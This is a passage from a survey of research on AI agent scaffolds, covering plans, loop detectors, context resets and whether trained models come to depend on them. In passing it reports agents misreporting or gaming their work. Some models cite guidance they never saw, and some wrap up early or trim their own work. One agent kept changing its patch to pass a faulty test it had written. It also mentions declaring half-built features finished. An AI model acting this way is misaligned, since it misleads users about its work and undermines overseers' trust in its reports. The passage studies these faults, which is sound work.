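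The researchers trained each version only once, and the later versions had more training than the earlier ones. They also removed the history, ledger and detector together, so the results don't show how much the model relied on the detector. A larger model (35 billion parameters) gained little from gradual withdrawal, since before that stage it already scored 80.6 when given only tools.

Models trained to imitate supported runs can also learn to mention support they don't have. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that in 12.2 to 46.0% of test runs, models trained on skill-guided runs, but without the skills in their input, referred to guidance they could not see. Rewriting those sentences in the training data, or leaving them out of the training signal, cut the share from 46.0% to 3.4% in one shopping experiment without reducing success. An agent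 that cites a nonexistent plan has learned to talk about plans, which may not help it stay on task.

Some evidence suggests that a model can keep a planning habit after the scaffold is removed. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), a model practiced mathematics with a scaffold that made it plan before solving. It later performed as well or better without the scaffold and still broke problems into parts. This fits the stronger version of the view that scaffolds teach planning, but the problems were self-contained and did not require the model to keep a plan through a long series of actions.

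Some scaffolds are harder to replace. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes settings in which more training data and more rounds of training did not reproduce what a scaffold did. In modular arithmetic, a model matched and eventually exceeded the scaffold's accuracy once it learned to reason at greater length. A scaffold can call a model many times, so a model that replaces it may need more steps of its own. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) found that training a model on its own successful runs could make a scaffold unnecessary, depending on the model's size.

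### Constant support, fading and paired runs

Shi and colleagues also tested SkillRL, a method that keeps its skills during training and afterward. They measured its success on ALFWorld with the skills and then without them:

| Model size | SkillRL with skills | SkillRL without skills | Ordinary reinforcement learning, never any skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.9% |
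| 7 billion parameters | 91.4% | 84.8% | 71.7% |

Both models depended on the skills, but only the smaller one ended up worse than a model that never had them. The larger one was 13 points better. Some of that lead may come from SkillRL's initial training on demonstrations, which ordinary reinforcement learning did not include, but the smaller model had the same kind of initial training and still fell far behind.

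Constant support therefore favors dependence, but does not rule out learning. Fading support favors learning if the model can already succeed often enough to improve alone, because its reward depends on unaided success by the end of training. Withdrawing help too early can leave a weak model with few successes to learn from, while keeping it too long lets the model continue to rely on the prompt. Paired runs avoid the need to choose when to withdraw help, because the model practices alone from the beginning. They work best when training credits unaided success separately, as in SKILLC, or directly teaches the model to repeat its supported actions without help, as in SIRI.

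A developer could apply the same idea to a repetition detector. In the earlier example, the push against looping was 0.126 without a detector and 0.025 with one that rescued 80% of looping runs. If the developer turned the detector off in half of the runs, the average push would be

(0.126 + 0.025) / 2 = 0.076.

That push is three times as strong as it would be with the detector always on, and half of the runs would still benefit from the detector. The calculation assumes that the model loops equally often with and without the detector, and that training compares each run with others in the same condition. None of these experiments paired runs with and without a repetition detector.

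## Whether models trained with plans come to depend on them

A model can come to depend on plans only if it follows them, and many agents follow them loosely. Developers put a plan in the prompt, but usually nothing stops the agent from skipping steps or reordering them. An agent without a plan may still work methodically, because training has given it a routine for familiar tasks.

### How closely agents follow a plan

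In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, the bug-fixing scaffold that LivePlan also uses. They tested four models with eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan has the four phases that LivePlan tracks: finding the code, reproducing the bug, patching it and validating the patch. One version had no plan. Others left out reproduction or validation, added a phase, or put the patch before reproduction. Another repeated the standard plan every five steps.

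Their score for plan compliance has three parts:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear anywhere in the run.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does other kinds of work.

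The score is the geometric mean of the three:

plan compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

In one failed run, the agent began reproducing the bug at step 1, started looking for the relevant code at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. Reproducing, patching and validating come in the planned sequence, so order is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, its compliance is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91. Another agent went straight from finding the code to patching it and then submitted. Its coverage and order are both 0.5, so its compliance is about 0.63.

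The score counts only the first appearance of each phase. An agent that alternates between patching and validating ten times can still score 1, so high compliance does not rule out thrashing.

The four models followed the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters, went through the phases in order but added work of its own. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but left phases out, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied clearly more in successful runs than in failed ones, but the other two did not. GPT-5 mini, if anything, complied slightly more in its failed runs, probably because it followed the plan most closely on the bugs it was least likely to fix.

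Without a plan, each model fell back on a workflow of its own:

| Model | Usual course without a plan | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | All four phases, with extra work in between | Small |
| GPT-5 mini | Finds, patches and validates, often without reproducing | Small |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mostly finds and patches | Larger |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly finds and patches | Largest |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models learned these workflows in training. They did not vary the training, but the explanation is plausible because several public scaffolds use much the same plan. It also adds a fourth possibility to the three dispositions described earlier (obeying supplied plans, making plans, and having settled preferences), which is that a model has learned a fixed routine for one type of task. Such a routine looks like planning on familiar tasks, but it gives the agent no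 way to decide what to do on a new one. On 31 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, average compliance was 13% lower, and the two DeepSeek models spent most of their effort alternating between finding code and patching it.

The models sometimes followed these routines instead of the plan. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. When the plan left reproduction out, both Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug anyway, but they succeeded notably less often.

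Liu and colleagues find that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan, but part of that harm has little to do with planning. DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs when its plan left out the reproduction step, and in 413 runs when the only change was a request for a summary at the end, which should have been harmless. The GPT-5 mini results are better evidence that an incomplete plan does harm. When the plan omitted validation, the model succeeded much less often and submitted wrong patches that it would otherwise have caught.

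Even the standard plan could trap an agent in the kind of loop that plans are meant to prevent. Each model had between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed without the plan but never with it. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a test for the bug, but the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to pass it.

Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models succeed more often. Mehta and Datta, who used replay pairing to measure how a plan's influence fades, found that reminders hardly helped in household tasks. This may be because SWE-agent's four phases suit almost any bug and stay valid throughout a run, while a household agent writes its plan before it has seen most of the rooms.

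### Plans that agents write themselves

Agents also depart from plans they wrote themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models choose a type of plan, write one, and then work step by step with the plan in the prompt. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. Agents followed the whole plan in 12 to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web, depending on the model and the benchmark, and in 42 to 68% on WebArena, another web benchmark.

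Agents were less likely to complete longer plans in order, partly because longer plans have more steps that an agent might not carry out. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 85% completes a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. This effect roughly accounts for the results of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Mind2Web, where the completion rate fell from 39% for plans of four or five steps to 10% for plans of eight to ten. It does not account for the results of Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, where the rate fell from 50% for plans of four or five steps to 5% for plans of six or seven. A constant probability per step would predict about 36% for those longer plans.

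The exact rates are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an action fulfills a step. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35.

Oota and colleagues also built scaffolds that controlled the order of work themselves. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rates were:

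| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Scaffold enforces a fixed plan | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Scaffold takes one step, then revises the rest | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Scaffold divides the task into subgoals | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Scaffold tries several plans and selects one run | 91.8% | 40.0% |

Enforcing a fixed plan accounts for little of the improvement. Compared with putting the plan in the prompt, it added 7.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent still did slightly worse than with no plan. The larger gains came from dividing the work or trying several plans. Trying several plans also gives the agent several attempts, but on ALFWorld it still scored 12 to 38 points higher than the best of three runs without a plan.

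This study did not train any models. By the earlier calculation, a model trained inside a scaffold that enforces every step would learn little about keeping to a plan.

### Trained models under unfamiliar scaffolds

A model that has learned the routine of one scaffold should do worse in another. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested this with software that translates messages between a scaffold and a model, so that any model can run inside any scaffold. They compared four models trained for coding with the two models that the developers had started from. Two of the four, SWE-Lego and Nebius, had learned only from runs in OpenHands. The scores are success rates on SWE-bench Verified, and the last column is a calculation from them:

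| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | Share of OpenHands score kept in mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% | 28% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% | 71% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% | 49% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 56% |
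| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% | 41% |

OpenCode, like Claude Code, has a separate planning phase. Mini-swe-agent is a scaffold of about a hundred lines that only runs commands. Thangarajah and colleagues note that the trained models' scores vary more than the starting models' scores. They conclude that training created the dependence on scaffolds and think planning habits are a main cause.

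The table supports this less strongly than the spread in points suggests. Qwen3-32B, which had none of this training, scores 72% lower with mini-swe-agent than with OpenHands, and all three models built on it lose a smaller share. Only Nebius loses a larger share than its starting model. SWE-Lego has the widest spread, mainly because OpenCode could not read the format of its tool calls. Across the other three scaffolds, its scores differ by 15 points, compared with 21 for Qwen3-32B.

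Training also helped in unfamiliar scaffolds. Every trained model beat its starting model in every scaffold, except SWE-Lego in OpenCode. One model went from 8.0% to 37.6% in mini-swe-agent, which it would not have done if it had learned only the routine of one scaffold. So only part of what these models learned depends on having a scaffold like the one they trained in.

Training in several scaffolds may not remove the dependence. Nex-N1 had varied training data and still did poorly in mini-swe-agent. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with Qwen3-8B in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They first trained the model by imitation, then applied reinforcement learning to stored runs from four scaffolds. One version compared each run only with runs of the same task in the same scaffold, while the other compared it with runs of that task in all four.

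Suppose four attempts at a task succeed in scaffold A and four fail in scaffold B. The first method gives every run an advantage of zero, because the runs in each group have the same reward. The second gives the successes +1 and the failures −1. The second method therefore uses more of the data (the first gave 55.1% of runs an advantage of zero), but it also reinforces habits that may suit only the tools in scaffold A.

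Neither method raised the success rate much. Averaged over the four scaffolds, reinforcement learning added 0.48 points with the first method and 0.77 with the second, and the margin of error for the larger gain included zero. In a fifth scaffold, not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. Success rates varied far more between scaffolds, from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands.

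The comparison shows that the choice of scaffold mattered much more than this round of training. The difference does not measure how much the model depends on its training, because some scaffolds are better for this kind of work and Aider ran as a plain conversation without tool calls. The mix of searching, editing and testing also hardly changed with training. It differed at least 59 times more between scaffolds than between the model before and after reinforcement learning, although some of that difference is unavoidable because the scaffolds have different tools.

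Le and colleagues worked with a model that solved only about 6% of tasks, and they reused stored runs instead of collecting new ones as the model improved. They also didn't compare it with a copy trained in a single scaffold. Their results are therefore weak evidence that training in several scaffolds can't work, but there is no sign in them that it taught this model a way of planning that carries over between scaffolds.

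### Imitating plans and imitating the work

Training on plans themselves might produce something more portable. Thangarajah and colleagues first tested how much plans helped Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a coding model, in Claude Code. The model fixed 42.8% of the bugs without a plan, 48.2% after writing its own, and 57.8% with one from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before the other model began its 100 turns of work. A stronger model's plan therefore contains discoveries about the bug as well as an order of steps, and as with LivePlan's advisor, the two are hard to separate.

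They then had another model, GLM-4.7, plan and fix bugs in Claude Code, and kept 576 successful runs. One copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B learned from the planning phase of these runs, and a second copy learned from the planning and the execution. All of the following tests took place in Claude Code:

| Training | Without a plan | After writing a plan | Gain from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% | 5.4 points |
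| Planning only | 53.8% | 53.2% | −0.6 points |
| Planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% | 3.0 points |

Training with plans did not make these models dependent on writing them. The last column shows the internalization gap, which here is the difference between how well the agent does with its own plan and without one. The gap shrank in both copies, and both did better without a plan than the original model did with one.

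Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish explicit planning, which means writing a plan and using it, from implicit planning, which covers the turn-by-turn habits that a scaffold encourages, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. They argue that both copies learned implicit planning, since both improved without a plan, but that only the second learned to use an explicit plan, because only its training data included work that followed one.

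The first claim depends on what the planning phase contains. That phase supplied 14,162 examples from 576 runs, or about 25 per run, so most of them can't have been finished plans. The model was largely imitating how GLM-4.7 explores unfamiliar code, a skill that helps with fixing bugs even if it doesn't count as planning. GLM-4.7 was also the strongest open model the researchers had at the time, and they kept only its successes, so some of the 10 or 11 points may come from copying a better model. The researchers acknowledge that they lack the controls that would settle this, such as a copy of the model trained on execution alone.

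The evidence for the second claim is weak. With one attempt at each of 500 tasks, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about three points if the runs are independent. The improvements over the untrained model are more than three times the standard error, but the second copy's 3.0-point gain from writing a plan is no larger than it. The effect of writing a plan differs between the two copies by 3.6 points, which is less than the standard error of about 4.5 for that comparison. Using the same tasks throughout probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not enough to show that the two kinds of planning are separate.

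The copy trained on both phases kept its skill in a newer version of Claude Code, where it fixed 54.6% of the bugs without a plan. In other scaffolds, the improvement was much smaller:

| Scaffold | Improvement without a plan | Gain from writing a plan, before training | Gain from writing a plan, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 10.0 points | 5.4 points | 3.0 points |
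| OpenCode | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| mini-swe-agent | 3.8 points | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |

Thangarajah and colleagues read the gains in the last two scaffolds as a sign that the model learned a structural skill. The gains are all positive, which counts against pure memorization. But between three-fifths and five-sixths of the improvement without a plan disappeared outside Claude Code. The simplest account is that the model mostly learned how a stronger model works in Claude Code, and learned a smaller amount that helps in any scaffold.

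Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) made part of the missing comparison in *Learning When to Plan*. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, by imitating 1,024 runs of a larger model. One copy was trained on the larger model's plans and actions, and the other on the same actions without the plans. The copy trained with plans made more progress in the game throughout training and stayed closer to the original model.

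Both copies had the same teacher, so a stronger teacher can't explain the better result. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the plans explain the actions and so make them easier to learn. However, only the copy trained with plans also wrote them while it played. Its advantage might come from having a plan in the prompt during the game, in which case preventing the model from writing plans would remove the advantage.

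### Rewarding agents for following and writing plans

Imitation teaches a model to copy plans whether or not they are useful. Reinforcement learning can reward them for their results, or reward the agent for obeying them. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, did both, in three stages:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, supplies the plan. The agent scores 2 for an action that fully matches the current step, 1 for a partial match and 0 for a departure. It also earns reward for correct formatting and for finishing the task efficiently.
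2. The agent learns to write plans, and DeepSeek-V3 scores them for correctness, clarity and format.
3. The agent plans and acts, and earns reward only for formatting and for the final result.

Throughout, the agent revises the rest of its plan after every action. The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning without plans, on six sets of household tasks, puzzles and navigation tasks. They also tested the original models with prompts alone. The average scores were:

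| Starting model | Prompt without a plan | Prompt with a plan | Reinforcement learning without plans | PilotRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 48.7 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 53.0 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

PilotRL came first with every model. But plans gave an average lead of 5.6 points before training and 4.9 points after it. Having a plan in the prompt may simply help during the test, about as much as it did before training, so the results don't show that training with plans taught the agent anything it could use without them.

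Another experiment comes closer to a test of dependence. Lu and colleagues took the Llama model trained with PilotRL and let it revise its plan less often in BabyAI, a grid world that it had not trained on:

| Training | Plan revised | Score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PilotRL | Every step | 68.2 | 15.8 |
| PilotRL | Every two steps | 62.6 | 18.2 |
| PilotRL | Every five steps | 53.3 | 24.5 |
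| Reinforcement learning without plans | No plan | 59.7 | Not reported |

When its plan could be a few steps old, the agent did worse than one never trained with plans. It had learned to follow its plan, but apparently not to recognize when the plan was out of date. Revising a plan also gives the model more time to reason, which may explain some of the difference.

The agent did best when it reconsidered all its remaining steps after every action. This counts somewhat against the view that scaffolds teach models to rely on stable plans, and revising a plan this often gives the least protection against cyclic preferences.

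DeepSeek-V3 simulated the environments and judged the results, so the scores partly reflect its standard for a good run. Its judgments matched those of human experts in about 98% of a sample of cases, but that check did not test how realistic the simulated environments were.

Paglieri and colleagues gave their agent more control over planning by letting it choose, at each step of Crafter, whether to write a new plan or continue with the old one. Reinforcement learning rewarded progress in the game and penalized the agent for the length of its plans. They had reason to expect that planning at every step would be a mistake, because an untrained 70-billion-parameter model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In a separate network-search task, that model retraced its steps most often when it planned before every move, so constant planning can produce thrashing.

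Reward alone did not teach the smaller model to plan. Without imitation training first, the copy that could plan did worse after reinforcement learning than the copy that only acted. After imitation, the planning copy learned faster and reached harder goals than the copy that only acted.

Reinforcement learning also increased the share of plans that the agent completed, from 16% after imitation alone to 20%, and the share it abandoned for good reason, from 35% to 41%. These figures come from a judging model's assessments. If the two categories don't overlap, the agent still neither completed nor sensibly abandoned about two plans in five.

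When the researchers increased the penalty for writing plans, the agent wrote fewer and its results suffered little. They think it had begun to internalize planning, so it no longer had to write out its reasoning. Many of its plans may also have simply stopped making a difference, in which case a higher penalty would remove them without hurting its results much, even if no planning had moved into the model's weights.

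The trained agent could also follow plans written by people. With these plans, it collected a diamond, which completes the game and which it never managed alone. It also carried out a plan to enter a cave and seal itself in with a stone for the night, which the researchers never saw it do in training. Being rewarded for acting on its own plans had made the agent better at following human plans than it was after imitation alone.

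### What each kind of training taught

The experiments point to different lessons, and some of them could be mistaken for one another if a developer tested the model only in its usual setup:

| Training | What the model probably learned | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training of the four bug-fixing models | A routine for fixing bugs | The researchers did not vary the training |
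| Imitating planned runs in Claude Code | Mostly how to work in Claude Code | A stronger model produced the runs |
| Reinforcement learning in four scaffolds | Little that carried over to a fifth | The model rarely succeeded at all |
| Rewards for following, then writing, plans | To follow an up-to-date plan | Plans help about as much without training |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a charge for plans | When to write a plan, and how to follow one | The training used one small model and one game |

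Only the last row gives much support to the stronger version of the view, in which the model acquires its own habit of planning. Even there, the prompt included an option to plan, so the model learned when to use that option and might not plan in a scaffold without it.

Whether a model seems to depend on plans also varies with the test. The model that imitated planned runs did well with no plan, while the PilotRL agent did badly with an old one. These results are compatible because an agent with no plan can fall back on its routine, but an agent that has learned to obey plans may keep following an outdated one when its own judgment would be better. A developer who tests only by removing the plan could miss this tendency to follow outdated plans.

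## Whether scaffolds remain as models improve

Developers often remove parts of a scaffold when a better model comes out. The effect depends on whether training continues. If the developer turns off a repetition detector and keeps training, loops lower the reward by the full amount again, so training fully discourages them again. If the developer turns it off only after training, users encounter whatever tendency to loop is left. If it stays on permanently, the tendency may never become visible.

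If scaffolds weaken the pressure toward coherence, that effect will last only as long as models need scaffolds.

### Early wrap-up near the context limit

In the best-documented case, a newer model made part of a scaffold unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, a behavior sometimes called "context anxiety". Compression did not solve the problem, so Anthropic had the scaffold clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. Claude Opus 4.5 did not stop early in the same scaffold, so these resets only added delay, cost and complexity.

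The question of what happens to a fault while a scaffold compensates for it also applies to stopping early, which is neither a loop nor a preference cycle.

*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two members of Anthropic's staff (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), places the fault's disappearance one model later, at Opus 4.6. A milder form then appeared in a much stronger model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session or trims its own work, most often when the scaffold shows it a countdown of remaining tokens, and recommends hiding the countdown. Because this part of the scaffold helps to cause the fault, a developer who tested the model without a countdown might conclude that the fault no longer existed.

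Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* still suggests telling the model not to stop just because a session is long. This may only be a precaution, since the guide mainly describes turns that the model ends by promising further work or needlessly asking for permission.

### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Prithvi Rajasekaran, who built Anthropic's scaffold with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, first tried to simplify it by cutting most of it at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time. As Anthropic describes it, the outcome was:

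| Part of the scaffold | What happened to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Removed with Opus 4.5 | The model largely stopped wrapping up early |
| Sprints, each covering one feature | Removed with Opus 4.6 | The model could build coherently without them |
| Evaluation after every sprint | Moved to the end of the build | The model needed fewer checks along the way |
| Planner | Kept | Without it, the generator built simpler applications |
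| Compression | Kept | It let one session continue as the history grew |

With the simplified scaffold, Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth using when the model can't do a task reliably alone, and is unnecessary overhead otherwise.

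These were one developer's judgments of particular builds, without success rates for each removal. Removing one part at a time can also mislead when two parts do the same job. If a plan and a detector each prevent the same loop, the loop returns only when both are removed.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company has since removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The Fable 5 guide adds that skills written for earlier models can make Fable 5's work worse because they are too prescriptive.

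Some of the remaining advice closely resembles the safeguards against a settings cycle. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes an instruction for Opus 4.6 to choose an approach and not revisit it unless new information directly contradicts its reasoning. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends that summaries preserve which approaches the agent tried or set aside, and why. The coding agent could learn from such a summary why it had left the database. The instruction for Opus 4.6 is meant to limit excessive thinking, and neither instruction proves that the models would cycle between approaches without it.

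### Why a part becomes unnecessary

A new model might no longer need a part of the scaffold because it is more capable in general, because it trained inside the scaffold and learned its routine, or because developers trained it against the specific fault that the part corrected.

In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), three models searched the web with the same compression setup. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% accuracy however large its compression budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The natural explanation is that the later models are more capable in general, but they may also have had more practice with compression in training, which would produce the same pattern.

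Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested models on 80 coding tasks, both in their developers' own scaffolds and in a neutral one. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. The margins of error allow a difference of several points in either direction.

Newer models vary more in how much they depend on their own scaffolds. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) analyzed tests by the software company Ramp and found that moving to a generic scaffold lowered Fable 5.2's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-6 Luna's by 9.8. The blogger suggests that smarter models depend less on their own scaffolds. However, GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although they score almost the same on a general index of capability (42 and 41). Something besides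 capability must matter, perhaps how each developer trained its model.

Training inside a scaffold can teach a model to operate it without teaching it much about the task. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separated the two with a method called harness rehearsal, which rewrites tasks so that the instructions spell out every operation, leaving the model only to carry them out through the scaffold. On a test of tool use over several turns, a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 32.5% after rehearsal alone, 8.5% after imitating real solutions from other scaffolds, and 58.8% after both. A model may therefore stop failing in a scaffold partly because it has learned the scaffold's commands.

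Other results fit this explanation. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning improved one model by 0.6 points in its own scaffold and by 22.6 points in Codex. Much of the larger gain may have come from learning an unfamiliar interface. What a model learns in a scaffold can also fail to help when the scaffold is removed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that training a model on its runs in a specialized scaffold left its success rate at 12% on a chemistry benchmark without that scaffold, because models trained this way tried to use tools they no longer had.

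Developers may have trained models specifically against early wrap-up. Prabaker and Wilson's talk describes a cycle in which developers find a gap in a model, compensate for it in the scaffold, train the model on that ability and then drop the compensation. The talk does not establish that Anthropic did this for early wrap-up, and outsiders cannot easily work out the cause from a release. In McAteer's *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (2026), Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the architecture behind today's language models, recalls that scaffolds, later-stage training and the underlying models all changed around the end of 2025, and that he found it hard to pin down what had made agents so much better.

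The explanations make different predictions about tests without the part in question:

| Explanation | The same fault in an unfamiliar scaffold | Related faults that nobody trained against |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Stays away | Become rarer too |
| Training inside the scaffold | May return | Become rarer mainly in the familiar scaffold |
| Training aimed at the fault | Stays away if training covered varied scaffolds | Change little |

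Declaring a half-built feature finished might be a fault related to early wrap-up. For a stronger test, a developer could train three copies of one model: one on general tasks without the scaffold, one on ordinary tasks inside it, and one on examples of early wrap-up. Comparing all three without the resets would show which kind of training made the resets unnecessary.

How long a hidden tendency is likely to last depends on whether faults disappear as general capability improves or developers remove them one by one. If they disappear with general capability, a scaffold only has to compensate for a fault until the next model arrives. If developers remove them one by one, they have to notice each fault first. Early wrap-up was easy to notice because work stopped. A cyclic preference that a plan always settles causes no failed runs, so developers are unlikely to notice it and train it away.

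### When a model can do without a support

Deciding whether to retire a support takes more than the internalization gap, which Wang and colleagues call the gain, because the gap is also near zero when the model fails with or without the support. They scored each model on tasks built from the skills. *A* is the average score with the skill and *U* the score without it, both between 0 and 1:

| State | Score with the skill (*A*) | Score without it (*U*) | Gain (*A* − *U*) | What to do |
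|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalized | At least 0.7 | At least 0.7 | Usually small | Retire the skill |
| Skill works | At least 0.7 | Below 0.4 | Large | Keep it |
| Uncovered | Below 0.4 | Below 0.4 | Usually small | Repair it or keep it for other models |

For 82 of the 844 skills in the main set, the score was 1 with or without the skill, and for another 18 it was 0 either way. All 100 therefore had a gain of exactly zero. Running the same tasks more often would measure the gain more precisely but could not separate the two groups.

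Wang and colleagues compared a published rule, which retires a skill when its gain is between −0.10 and 0.10, with a rule that retires it when *U* is at least 0.8. With Qwen3.6-27B, the gain rule retired 42 of the 73 uncovered skills. The *U* rule retired none, but only because uncovered skills by definition have a *U* below 0.4. A fairer check used one task to decide whether to retire a skill and another to classify it. In that check, the gain rule retired uncovered skills in 45% of cases and the *U* rule in 14%, based on only 29 decisions.

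A high unaided score can also mean that the task was too easy to need the skill. The researchers therefore trusted a task only if the skill raised another model's score by more than 0.1. Nearly half of the tasks with a *U* of at least 0.8 failed this test. For 37% of skills, the verdicts also conflicted between at least two of the four models.

The practical damage from the gain rule is less clear. When the researchers deleted the retired skills from a separate benchmark, they detected no loss under either rule, although deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points.

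A rule that retires scaffolds when they add little to the success rate would also have retired the repetition blocker in *DeLoop*, even though the model had not learned to stop repeating itself. The blocker changed the success rate by only 0.2 points, but the model still proposed repeats in about 70% of tasks.

A detector that rarely fires is harder to judge. The model may have stopped looping, or it may word each repetition differently, as K2-Horizon did, so the detector misses it. A plan may be preventing loops before they trigger the detector, or the test tasks may be too short for loops to develop.

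Success rates will seldom show whether a loop detector still helps. Suppose the agent loops in 1% of runs, and the detector raises the success rate of those runs from 0.10 to 0.58, as in the earlier example. Overall success then rises by about half a percentage point. If about 70% of runs succeed, it would take roughly 73,000 runs in each condition for that difference to reach two standard errors.

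An easy way to test whether a model still needs a loop detector is to let the detector record loops without acting on them. The developer can then inspect the runs where it would have acted, and use a looser measure to find loops in which the wording changes. The test should include tasks on which some other model does loop, and the developer should repeat it for each new model and with the plan removed. Even if 300 runs contain no loops, the true rate could still be about 1%.

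If the detector proves almost unnecessary, the developer can turn it off for tests and some training runs but keep it for users, since it is only a few lines of code. Its alerts may also reveal faults in the scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds and found that failures in OpenCode typically involved idle loops with both models. In a small test reported in *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), agents were given a build that took 35 seconds in a scaffold that cut off every command after 20 seconds. The agents spent eight to ten turns struggling with the build, and only one of four runs succeeded. All four runs succeeded when the model could set its own time limit.

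### New work for scaffolds

Anthropic expects the useful scaffolds to change as models improve, but doesn't expect their range to shrink. Developers who no longer need scaffolds for a two-hour task may attempt a task that takes days. The Fable 5 guide recommends keeping notes that carry lessons between runs. It also recommends having separate agents with fresh context check the work, because they tend to do better than a model reviewing its own.

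Some new designs work only with strong models. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a scaffold in which a second copy of the model reviews and edits the agent's steps. On the chemistry benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this scaffold scored 57%, about the same as the 58% for a scaffold made of ordinary code. With the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it did much worse, scoring 36% against 48% for the code scaffold. The reviewer replaced two-thirds of the steps it examined, and its edits did more harm than good.

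Larger volumes of work create problems that no single agent can solve. Anthropic reports that its engineers' daily code merges grew more than tenfold, until the system for combining changes became the main bottleneck in development and the company had to replace it.

Teams of agents can also go in circles for a reason that has nothing to do with incoherent individuals. Suppose three agents rank the designs for storing settings as follows:

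| Agent | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database | Environment variables | Plain file |
| 2 | Environment variables | Plain file | Database |
| 3 | Plain file | Database | Environment variables |

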